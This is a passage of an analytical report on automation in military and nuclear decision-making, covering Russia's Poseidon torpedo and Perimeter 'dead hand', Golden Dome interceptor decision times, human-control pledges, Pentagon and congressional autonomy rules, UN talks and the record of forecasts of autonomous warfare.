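Speed matters less if Poseidon is, as Nilsen says, a second-strike weapon for use after the first exchange of a nuclear war. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, instead list it among weapons that might disable American nuclear command before it could respond. It is hard to believe that a torpedo could do this. O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, points out that Poseidon cannot reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of American nuclear forces, and probably could not get close enough to Washington to threaten the leadership there. It could destroy a submarine base, but some American missile submarines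 are always at sea.

### Can anyone call it back?

Poseidon has to navigate for itself, like any uncrewed vehicle on a long underwater voyage. At a depth of 1,000 metres, even the lowest-frequency signals that navies have sent to submarines would fall to about a million-billionth of their strength. Over Poseidon's full range, a drift of 0.2 percent would put it 20 kilometres off course unless it corrected its position against the seabed. Navigating for itself does not let it choose a target. If a planner picks the port before launch, Poseidon is on rung 1.

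A ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch, but it arrives in about 30 minutes. During Poseidon's eight-day voyage, the two sides might agree a ceasefire, or Russia's leaders might learn that the attack they were answering was a false alarm. Public accounts do not show whether Poseidon can receive orders on the way. Designers could make it rise at set times to listen for them, though this would make it easier to find, or have it listen for a coded sound, which an enemy might try to imitate. In August 2026, the Russian news site Lenta.ru billed the strike as "impossible to cancel", but this slogan tells us little about how Poseidon works.

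A human order to launch Poseidon doesn't settle what the torpedo should do if it receives no further messages. It could carry on and strike, but then its own government may be unable to stop it. It could wait near the coast for a final order, but then it could not retaliate if the people who give orders had been killed. A designer might be tempted by a rule such as "wait for a week, and strike if no message comes". Under that rule, a person would still launch the torpedo, but the machine would decide to retaliate, taking silence as the sign that its country had been destroyed, which would put it on rung 5. Nothing public suggests that Russia has programmed Poseidon this way.

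Burevestnik, Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, raises the same question less sharply because radio can reach it in flight. It made its first long-range flight on 21 October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025). Its range lets it take roundabout routes that air-defence radars do not cover. Its controllers could turn it back only if it had a suitable receiver and someone was still able to send the message.

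### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union built a system for the case in which nobody was left. Its official name was Perimeter, and Western writers call it the "dead hand". The usual account of how it worked rests largely on former Soviet officers, above all Valery Yarynich, who worked on it and later described it to American journalists. By that account it went through these steps:

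1. Leaders who feared an attack switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as shock waves and radiation.
3. If they found such signs, the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff, the military's high command.
4. If it could not, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew could then fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

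On this account, Perimeter is below rung 5 because a person has to launch the rockets. But the machine determines when that person gains the authority to do so, and the crew would have little information except what came from the machine. They might refuse to launch, or they might regard the decision as already made.

Lowther and McGiffin put less weight on the crew. They liken Perimeter to a "dead man" switch and cite David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, which describes it as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. The two accounts are compatible if the crew made one decision and everything after it was automatic, but they conflict if the crew had no real choice. Perimeter's present condition is also uncertain. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, has said that it works and has been improved. Yesin was well placed to know,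 but a country can gain from such a claim even if it is false, because the claim may deter an attack.

### Does automatic retaliation let leaders wait?

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to calm leaders down. A government that sees missiles on its radar, and expects them to destroy its own missiles or kill its leaders, has a strong reason to launch on warning, before any warhead lands. If it knows that retaliation will follow in any case, it can wait to see whether the attack is real.

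An automatic retaliation system could keep leaders from launching on a false warning, but a fault in its sensors or software could also start a war. Whether it lowers the overall risk of accidental war depends on how often people and machines make mistakes. Suppose a crisis has a 10 percent chance of producing a false warning, and frightened leaders would launch on one false warning in twenty. The chance of an accidental nuclear war is then 0.5 percent. If an automatic system stops leaders from ever launching on warning but has a 0.1 percent chance of firing by mistake, the risk falls by four fifths. If its chance of firing by mistake is 1 percent, the risk doubles.

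Perimeter's designers tried to keep that chance low by requiring several signs at once. If three checks each have a 1 percent chance of a false reading in a crisis and fail independently, all three will fail together in one crisis in a million. But one event can cause all three to fail. A single bomb in Moscow, perhaps one that went off by accident, would shake the ground, spread radiation and cut the General Staff's telephone lines. If something like that happens in one crisis in a thousand, all three checks will fail together at least that often. Nobody has measured any of these rates, and a country could not test them without a nuclear war.

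Missile submarines give leaders another way to wait besides automatic retaliation, because they can hide through an attack and answer it days later. O'Brien suggests sending them out with a sealed "letter of last resort", in which the head of government tells the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed. The decision then passes to the captain, who can still look for evidence that the war is real.

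### The proposal for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need its own "dead hand", an automated system for nuclear retaliation, because new weapons were shortening the time a president has to decide. They estimate that a missile launched from land would arrive in about 30 minutes, one launched from a submarine in 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, in perhaps six. The president might have at most six minutes of that time to choose a response.

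They considered three other remedies: mobile missiles that could survive a surprise attack, striking first on good intelligence, and placing new American weapons close to an adversary's borders to push it towards arms control. Their fourth option was an AI system with "predetermined response decisions". The president would decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of attack. The system would detect an attack, pick the matching response and order it.

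The American system would go further than the Soviet Perimeter, which waited for explosions and a broken link to the leadership. It would act on its own assessment of weapons still in flight, even with the president alive, which would put it on rung 5. Lowther and McGiffin were tentative about it, however. They admitted that software cannot learn nuclear war by repeated practice, as it learned Go, and said their main concern was not which option America chose.

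O'Brien disputes the premise about warning time. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is hard to track, but on a long route it is slower than an ordinary missile and so gives more warning. Cruise missiles off the coast have threatened Washington since the Cold War. The argument is persuasive for weapons that cross an ocean, but less so for a fast missile launched from nearby, for which the six-minute estimate may be right.

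O'Brien's objection about data is harder to answer. Before a war, an enemy will feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting starts it will destroy some sensors and cut the links to others. A Go program always has the exact position of every stone, but a retaliation system would have to determine whether a lost signal meant a broken cable or a destroyed radar station. O'Brien doubts that people would do this well either, but he sees no sign that a computer would do better. He would protect leaders with mobile command posts, spare communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

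He also describes using AI to analyse intelligence rather than to make launch decisions. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of the Soviet ship Aleksandrovsk, first at a base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. They did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the crisis was over, and in the meantime American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island. Software that made the connection in time would have made a catastrophic decision less likely.

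### Who would want one?

The United States has the least to gain from a dead hand, because its submarines can already retaliate after even the worst attack on Washington. A dead hand is more tempting to a government with few nuclear weapons, no submarines that can reliably hide, and one ruler whose death might paralyse the state. Such a government fears decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders before they can give an order. Rendall and colleagues expect automated nuclear decisions to appeal to weaker states, and cite the Soviet dead hand as a precedent.

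North Korea comes closest to this description. Its 2022 nuclear law orders an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. Officers could carry out that order without a computer, so the law is not evidence that a machine controls retaliation. But it shows that a government can want automatic retaliation, and the difficulty of automating judgment is no safeguard if a government wants to retaliate without judgment.

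Leaders could also delegate to officers instead of software, but a ruler who fears a coup may trust a program more.

### A few minutes to stop a missile

Fear of decapitation also drives American missile defence. Golden Dome, the shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, gives priority to defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that a first stage would connect existing defences by 2028 and newer technologies would follow by 2035.

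A planned fleet of space-based interceptors would leave people the least time to act. These satellites would ram a missile while its engines are still burning and the bright flame makes it easy to follow. Once the engines stop, the missile releases its warheads and any decoys, leaving the defender with many more objects to sort. Twelve companies had passed ground tests by August 2026, but flight tests are not due to begin until 2027, so nobody yet has a working interceptor of this kind.

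*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) calculates how long an interceptor has to fly. It takes the burn time, which is the number of seconds the missile's engines run, and subtracts the release time, which is how long the defender takes to detect the launch, judge it a threat, choose an interceptor and fire.

| Missile | Burn time | Flight time left if release takes 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 45 seconds |
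|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15, North Korea | 289 s | 274 s | 259 s | 244 s |
| SS-18, Russia (lower estimate) | 245 s | 230 s | 215 s | 200 s |
| Topol, Russia | 186 s | 171 s | 156 s | 141 s |
| Hypothetical fast-burning missile | 100 s | 85 s | 70 s | 55 s |

The 45-second case comes from an older study by American physicists. A solid-fuel missile such as Topol may need 30 seconds to climb above the clouds, where satellites can see it, and the system needs another 15 seconds to calculate where it is going. In the 15-second case, which assumes a technical breakthrough, Stein and colleagues say there would be "functionally no decision time".

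Other estimates are stricter. *The "Golden Dome": Space-Based Interceptors and Their Implications*, a paper presented to the American Physical Society, says that even an automatic system probably could not fire at a solid-fuel missile until 45 seconds after launch, and would usually need at least 30 more seconds to tell whether the rocket was part of an attack. That would leave 111 seconds to intercept a Topol missile. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Golden Dome Billion Dollar Gamble*, estimates about 150 seconds of flight.

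### What a human decision costs

Each second a person spends deciding shortens the distance an interceptor can fly. If it travels at speed *v*, its reach is

*r* = *v* × (burn time − release time)

An interceptor travelling at 4 kilometres a second, with 141 seconds to fly, can reach a missile 564 kilometres away. The area it covers grows with the square of that distance. Because satellites keep moving, most are over the wrong part of the world at any moment, and the number a country needs is roughly inversely proportional to the area each one covers.

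If an officer takes a minute to approve a shot at a Topol, on top of the 45 seconds, the interceptor's flight time falls from 141 seconds to 81. The country then needs about three times as many satellites, because (141 ÷ 81)² is about 3. With the same delay, approval to fire at the fast-burning missile would come 5 seconds after its engines had stopped. A ten-second check would require only about 16 percent more satellites in the Topol case. A rich country could pay for that, but in ten seconds an officer can do little more than confirm what the screen shows.

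*The "Golden Dome"* estimates that defending the continental United States against ten solid-fuel missiles would take 40,000 interceptors with 30 seconds to assess each launch. Using automation to cut the release time from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the fleet needed against Topol by about a third, so officials will have a financial reason as well as a military one to remove people from the decision.

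### Who could approve a shot?

A president could not approve each interception, because reaching and briefing the president would take all the available time. A duty officer might be able to approve one if there were ten seconds to decide. Otherwise, somebody would have to give permission in advance, perhaps for a particular region or period, and the system would fire by itself within those limits.

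Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official quoted in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025), thinks machines will have to make the decisions. Guetlein described a more flexible system in September 2026, saying it can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat grows. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but object that this description doesn't specify who would change the level of automation. They want officials to write the rules beforehand and rehearse them, as Israel does with its automatic air-raid warnings. However, a mistaken interception is more serious than a false air-raid warning, because it destroys someone's rocket rather than sending people to shelters unnecessarily.

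Guetlein's arrangement fits a crisis that builds up over days but is poorly suited to a decapitation strike, which is meant to come as a surprise, when the slider is still set to peacetime. The space-based interceptors would then need an approval that may come too late, unless the government left them on automatic all year. This is less of a problem for existing ground-based interceptors, which hit warheads later in a flight of about half an hour, leaving time for an officer to check the track.

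In a year of automatic operation, a missile defence system would encounter many harmless launches. Stein and colleagues warn that a 15-second release time could lead it to attack peaceful space launches or small research rockets. Other governments could announce their launches in advance, but an attacker could also falsely announce a peaceful launch.

Even a correct interception involves a choice about who is at risk. If an interceptor destroys the booster, the warhead may survive and fall short of its target, possibly on a populated area or an allied country. Where it lands may depend on whether the program fires as early as possible or waits for a surer hit, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether the program should take the likely landing point into account.

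A fleet that chose its own targets and divided them up would be on rung 3 of the ladder, but would operate worldwide. It would not retaliate or move forces. Yet if it shot down a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite during a crisis, Beijing might treat this as the first shot of a war.

In *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein* (2026), the general told senators that the shield would "expand decision space". If the United States could stop the first few missiles, a president would be under less pressure to launch on warning, so automatic interception might help to keep humans in control of retaliation. This would require the shield to work and rivals not to build weapons that can get around it. Stein and colleagues think Russia and China could easily build such weapons, and O'Brien notes that Putin presented Poseidon and other new Russian weapons as a way past American defences. Poseidon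 is a torpedo that may spend days out of anyone's control.

### What governments have promised

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but their promises cover different things. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

| Statement | What it promises |
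|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop, in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
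| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role, with strict oversight by the country's leaders |

All four cover the decision to launch in some form. The American, British and French promise goes further because the word "informing" also covers the warning that leads to the decision. A president who ordered a strike because of a computer warning that no one had checked would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement but arguably not the three-country promise. The system that Lowther and McGiffin described would break the American promise, even though a president would have chosen the responses in advance.

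Guidance after launch gets less attention. The American promise includes decisions to end nuclear use, so it would be hard to keep with a weapon that nobody could recall. Russia's statement has no such phrase, so a Poseidon that sailed for eight days beyond recall would be consistent with it as long as a person had ordered the launch. Perimeter would probably be consistent with it too if the bunker crew has a real choice. Russia earlier told the United Nations that human control of weapons with AI was an important constraint, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them.

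None of the promises covers Golden Dome's interceptors, which destroy missiles by colliding with them and carry no nuclear warheads. The United States could let the interceptors fire automatically without breaking any of those promises.

The promises are also hard to check. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about what governments mean by "human in the loop" or "human control", and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets but sets no minimum time, so an officer with ten seconds to confirm a machine's choice would meet it.

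## Do laws and policies set a ceiling on autonomy?

Nuclear pledges cover a strategic decision, the order to launch. Most other written limits on military autonomy apply at the tactical level, to weapons that choose and attack targets. Few of them would stop a headquarters from letting software issue a campaign's orders, and military leaders can relax some of them without a legislature's approval.

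### The Pentagon's directive

The best-known policy is the US directive on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Both an officer who picks each target and one who switches on a ship's automatic gun against incoming missiles exercise judgment.

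The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. It requires two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its deployment. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend crewed bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles against incoming weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

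No waiver is publicly known, but the Pentagon says little about the reviews. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviews have ever stopped such a weapon.

In the fuel campaign, the directive would work roughly like this:

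| System | What people decide | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that steers to a depot | Which depot to hit | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review |
| Automatic gun on an escort ship | When to switch it on, and whether to stop it | Exempt from senior review |
| Drone that hunts fuel trucks | Which road to search | Senior review, twice |
| Program that orders nine days of strikes by crewed aircraft | Whether to release each bomb | The program is not a weapon; the usual rules apply to the bombs |

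### Does it cover a machine that runs a campaign?

The stated purpose of the Department of Defense directive is to govern autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. A rung 4 program that only writes and sends orders is not a weapon system on any ordinary reading. If it ordered pilots to bomb the railway on Monday and the depots on Wednesday, a person would still release every bomb, but the directive would not require anyone to approve the plan.

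The directive would be harder to avoid if the same program launched drones directly, because the program and drones together would select and engage targets without further human intervention. Officials could reasonably treat the combination as an autonomous weapon. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote in a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) that the directive's procedures are also meant to limit autonomous weapons to a geographical area and ensure that people can terminate their use. Drones confined to one stretch of road can't run much of a campaign, so the directive restricts a campaign run by weapons much more than one run by software at headquarters.

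CSIS proposes a wider definition of an autonomous weapon that includes command software. Adopting it would close part of this gap for the Pentagon, but the definition might still exclude a program that schedules a month of operations for human crews.

Other military rules may apply to such a program, including the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which guides how staffs choose what to attack and has been revised. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) reports that people initiate actions under current rules, but that the new text describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Sputnik is Russian state media and was relaying a Western press report about an internal document, so its account of the wording needs caution, though a spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs confirmed the revision. If the account is right, the doctrine comes closer than the directive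 to covering rung 4, but the military wrote it for itself and already expects that it may relax it.

### A policy under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. One aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had become public by early December.

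A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The Patriot accidents make this a reasonable worry, but a revision need not weaken safeguards. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update is a chance to tighten definitions that people keep confusing.

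The Pentagon's leaders can rewrite the directive, so it binds them less firmly than it binds officers and manufacturers. A law would be harder to change.

### What Congress might write into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027, which Congress had not passed by early September, would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also require that people be able to supervise covered systems, intervene and take manual control, and that the systems record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it is meant to regulate autonomous weapons rather than prevent them.

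The requirement to allow intervention could be strict or loose. If it means an operator must be able to stop the weapon at any moment, it rules out a mine like CAPTOR and any drone that keeps hunting after it loses its radio link. If a timer or a boundary on the map counts as a way to end the attack, both could pass. Much would depend on the officials who test the weapons. The bill gives an important part of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed cutting by two thirds.

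The bill covers military AI as well as weapons, so it comes closer than the directive to covering campaign software. It would require systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". But a general who let software issue nine days of orders could accept responsibility for the results without having read the orders. Being responsible would give the general a reason to be careful, but it wouldn't require the general to make the decision, as a rule on approval would.

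The bill is strictest on rung 5, the top of the ladder, where it would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That ban would not apply to software that answered an attack on a port by firing conventional missiles at refineries, though such software would also be on rung 5. The bill also would not ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed that ban in a separate bill.

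### Five seconds to decide

*Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper from ARI, an American AI policy group, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous system makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, provided they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

The five-second minimum comes from research on how quickly people can understand a situation. In less than about three seconds they can't form even a basic picture, and their understanding improves noticeably until about seven. One of the cited studies tested drivers of automated cars, and judging whether a distant vehicle is a fuel truck or a school bus may well take longer than judging traffic. The paper also says that with ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot accidents, the difference between automatic and manual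 modes loses its meaning, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second minimum. ARI responds that the minimum makes judgment possible but does not guarantee it, and that people also need training and displays that show why the machine made its recommendation.

The rule would have changed little in the best-known cases. Patriot, the source of much of the paper's evidence, would probably qualify for the defensive exemption. The reported 20-second reviews in Gaza are four times as long as the rule's five-second minimum, at which one officer could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes.

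The most serious objection to requiring a human decision is that communications can be lost, which ARI itself calls the strongest operational case for autonomy. If jamming cuts the link, a weapon that must wait for a person stops being useful. ARI replies that mistakes are also most dangerous then, because nobody can notice them or call the weapon back. The waiver would still allow attacks without a link, but a commander would have to justify each exception.

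This reply is persuasive for occasional missions. But in a war like Ukraine's, where jamming is routine, commanders might sign waivers for whole brigades, which would make the exception the normal way to fight. Congress would at least hear about the waivers, whereas outsiders don't hear when a unit changes a setting. The rule also wouldn't hinder missions on rung 1, where a pilot can take the five seconds before the drone loses its link.

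ARI's other proposal could apply at higher levels of command. Before the Pentagon bought an AI system, the maker would have to show that it was reliable and document its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. Training data can limit where a system works. Maven's image-recognition software was trained mainly on images from the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine when Russia invaded, until engineers added satellite pictures of Ukraine. A certificate for a planning program could list sending orders without review as an unsuitable use, which would limit rung 4 in a way that a five-second pause before an attack can't.

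### A supplier's conditions

Companies can also try to set limits by contract. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. According to ARI, the Pentagon chose to keep Claude's full capabilities rather than accept the company's guardrails. The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued the Trump administration in March. Meanwhile, Claude was reportedly running inside Maven during the strikes on Iran.

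Permission for "any lawful purpose" is broad because the main American policy prohibits no particular weapon. Anthropic's condition would have added a real limit on rung 2, but it might not have applied to Claude's work in Maven, where a person approves each strike. It is also unclear whether a Claude agent sending campaign orders to human crews would count as a fully autonomous weapon. A supplier's refusal constrains the military only until it finds another supplier, though it can still delay a programme, particularly if staff have built their tools on one company's model.

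### Ukraine, Russia and China

*Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (UNITED24 Media, August 2026) says that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. It also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if the ban is an internal ministry rule. Bondar had found no Ukrainian law limiting military AI, so the ministry could probably change such a rule without a vote in parliament.

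The ministry's own interceptor programme seems to conflict with the rule, because the system it announced in June requires no final permission after the operator's first click. Perhaps officials count that click as verification, or apply the rule less strictly to uncrewed targets. The tests in Crimea of software that selects its own targets are harder to reconcile with the rule.

A ministry rule is weakest when the army believes that keeping it will lose the war. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". That is too broad a description of Ukraine, which according to Kokhanovskyy did not repeat the 2024 test near Chasiv Yar more widely.

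Less is known about the rules inside the Russian and Chinese armed forces. Bajak reported that by November 2023 Russia, China, India, Iran and Pakistan had not signed an American-led pledge on the responsible military use of AI. If Ukrainian experts are right about the code in the Molniya drones, Russian forces already let some weapons find their own targets.

China has said more about what it would ban, but its definition is narrow. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal systems that, among other things, operate without human control throughout a task and cannot be stopped once they start. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all the listed features to be unacceptable, so one that can be switched off would be acceptable. A planning program that a general could interrupt would fall even further outside the definition.

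### The talks at the United Nations

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block or dilute a text that most others support.

An expert group spent three years on a draft. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that in early consultations in 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit all systems that do not allow meaningful human control, and some participants asked to restore earlier wording on predictability and reliability. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. A United Nations transcript describes the result as a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so governments had agreed on what the instrument might contain but not on whether it would be binding.

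The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with those elements. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). When the conference ended on 21 November, countries pledged further talks to develop new rules within two years. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, called the outcome a softened agreement without binding commitments.

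A weaker request drew broader support in the General Assembly. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that 156 states backed a 2025 resolution calling for work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation". Halfway through the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Dozens of governments may therefore be willing to endorse more work on a text without committing to a treaty.

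Even a binding version would probably not cover decisions above the level of a single attack. ThePrint reported that the draft under discussion in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. That wording describes rung 2 and would also cover a rung 3 swarm that finds its own targets, but not software that decides when a corps attacks and sends the orders to human crews.

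The laws of war would still apply to each attack in such a campaign. Commanders must direct attacks at military targets and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect. A strike on an isolated fuel depot could meet both conditions whether a general or a program had decided to hit the depots before the railway.

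## How good are predictions of fully autonomous warfare?

Written rules leave militaries plenty of room to delegate decisions to machines, so the spread of autonomy depends mainly on technology, money and commanders' choices. Officials and generals have predicted its pace for decades, and their dates have usually been too early. But most of the predictions whose dates have passed were about the number of uncrewed machines, and included little about which decisions those machines would make.

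### Predictions that have come due

| Who | When | Claim | Due | Rung | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | 2000 | A third of deep-strike aircraft will be uncrewed | 2010 | None needed | Missed |
| US Congress | 2000 | A third of ground combat vehicles will be uncrewed | 2015 | None needed | Missed |
| Pentagon | 2005 | Drones may start to do the work of fighters such as the F-15 | 2020–25 | Not stated | Missed; first production orders in 2026 |
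| Russian military-industrial officials | Reported January 2016 | 30 percent of combat power will be remotely controlled or robotic | 2025 | None needed | Missed by most measures |
| Pentagon (Replicator) | 2023 | Thousands of uncrewed systems in service | August 2025 | Not stated | Missed; hundreds in service |

Congress set its two goals in the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2001. The law specified remotely controlled technology, so the military could have met both goals without delegating any decisions to machines.

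In September 2007, less than three years before the aircraft deadline, the navy still had no uncrewed jet that could land on a carrier. *UAVs (Follow Up)*, a 2007 post on Military.com, describes how hard it would be to land a 20,000-pound aircraft that way. Northrop Grumman had recently won the contract for a demonstrator, the X-47B, which first flew in 2011. The army did no better with ground vehicles. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* quotes Heidi Shyu, then the army's acquisition chief, who called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. Robots had been useful for narrower jobs, such as dealing with roadside bombs.

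These were goals, and a legislature may set a goal it doesn't expect to reach in order to push a reluctant service. The Pentagon's 2005 strategy paper on uncrewed aircraft was closer to a forecast. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Without Fighter Pilots?*, a graph in the paper showed drones starting to take over from F-15s, F-16s and F-14s between 2020 and 2025. The article described this as surprising, because people had thought uncrewed air combat was much further away. The US Air Force didn't order its first uncrewed fighters until June 2026. The strategy paper also forecast that drones would complement newer fighters between 2025 and 2030, which could still happen.

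Russia's aim of making 30% of its combat power robotic is the hardest to score. The Dragon's Tales' *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016), a blog post, attributes it to a research programme approved by Russia's Military Industrial Committee. Russian officials were making similar promises at the time. Defaiya's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014) reports that Dmitry Rogozin, a deputy prime minister, had said robotics would be a top priority of the 2016–2025 arms programme. Defaiya's *Russian Army to Receive Next Generation Robots by 2025* (2016) reports that the head of the defence ministry's robotics centre said in February 2016 that a new generation of robots would enter service within a few years.

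Russia fell far short on ground robots. TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025) cites the defence minister, Andrey Belousov, as saying that industry and volunteer groups had delivered several hundred in 2024. In a speech to the United Nations excerpted in Meduza's *‘Putin is patient zero. He must be stopped’* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 248,964 Russian soldiers had been killed or badly wounded in the first eight months of 2026, about a thousand a day. This count comes from Russia's enemy, but even half that number would suggest that Russia's army still fights mostly with people.

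If "combat power" means the ability to destroy things, Russia may well have passed 30 percent. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) cites Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, as saying that drones account for up to 70 percent of the weapons and equipment lost in the war. But nearly all of those drones had a human pilot, so passing 30 percent in this sense would not tell us how much authority machines have.

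### Existing is easier than being in service

Predictions about what technology will be able to do have a better record. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from four non-fiction sources and one novel, all from about 1990 to 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), each judging only the subjects they knew. Kott and Perconti called the overall accuracy "quite high".

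One of the 81 statements was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate without a crew. Six of the eight experts who scored it gave it full marks, although three years earlier the army had fallen far short of Congress's goal of making a third of its ground vehicle fleet uncrewed. Both judgments are right, because Kott and Perconti required much less than Congress did. They counted a technology as available if a working system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically advanced country.

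The study has some weaknesses. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, changing "possible, if research succeeds" to "will be available", which makes the forecasts look less accurate than they were. Leaving out predictions that were vague or had no clear date has the opposite effect. The experts also worked for the US Army, whose research laboratory employs Kott and Perconti and has a reason to want long-range forecasts to look useful.

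Other studies are less encouraging. Kott and Perconti cite work by Fye and co-workers, who found that about 38 percent of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead came true, but only 14 percent of longer-range ones. Fye's test was fairly lenient. It counted a forecast as correct if the event happened early or late by up to 30 percent of the time between the forecast and its due date, so a ten-year forecast had three years of grace on each side. Even so, Congress would have missed both its goals, since their grace periods ended in 2013 and mid-2019. The grace period for Russia's goal would run until about the end of 2028.

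None of the five predictions in the table came true on time, if Russia's counts as a miss. A common rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives the next prediction of this kind a 1 in 7 (14 percent) chance of coming true on time. This matches Fye's figure only by coincidence, and five cases are too few for a precise estimate. Four of the five are also American, and well-known failures are easier to find than targets met without publicity.

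Getting a machine into service also depends on decisions that engineers can't foresee. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America’s Military Buying in 2026?* reports that the US government cancelled several prominent uncrewed programmes when development was nearly complete, because officials thought buying cheap systems off the shelf would be faster. Forecasts of when those machines would enter service would have been wrong even if they had correctly predicted when the machines would work.

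### Doubts that proved too cautious

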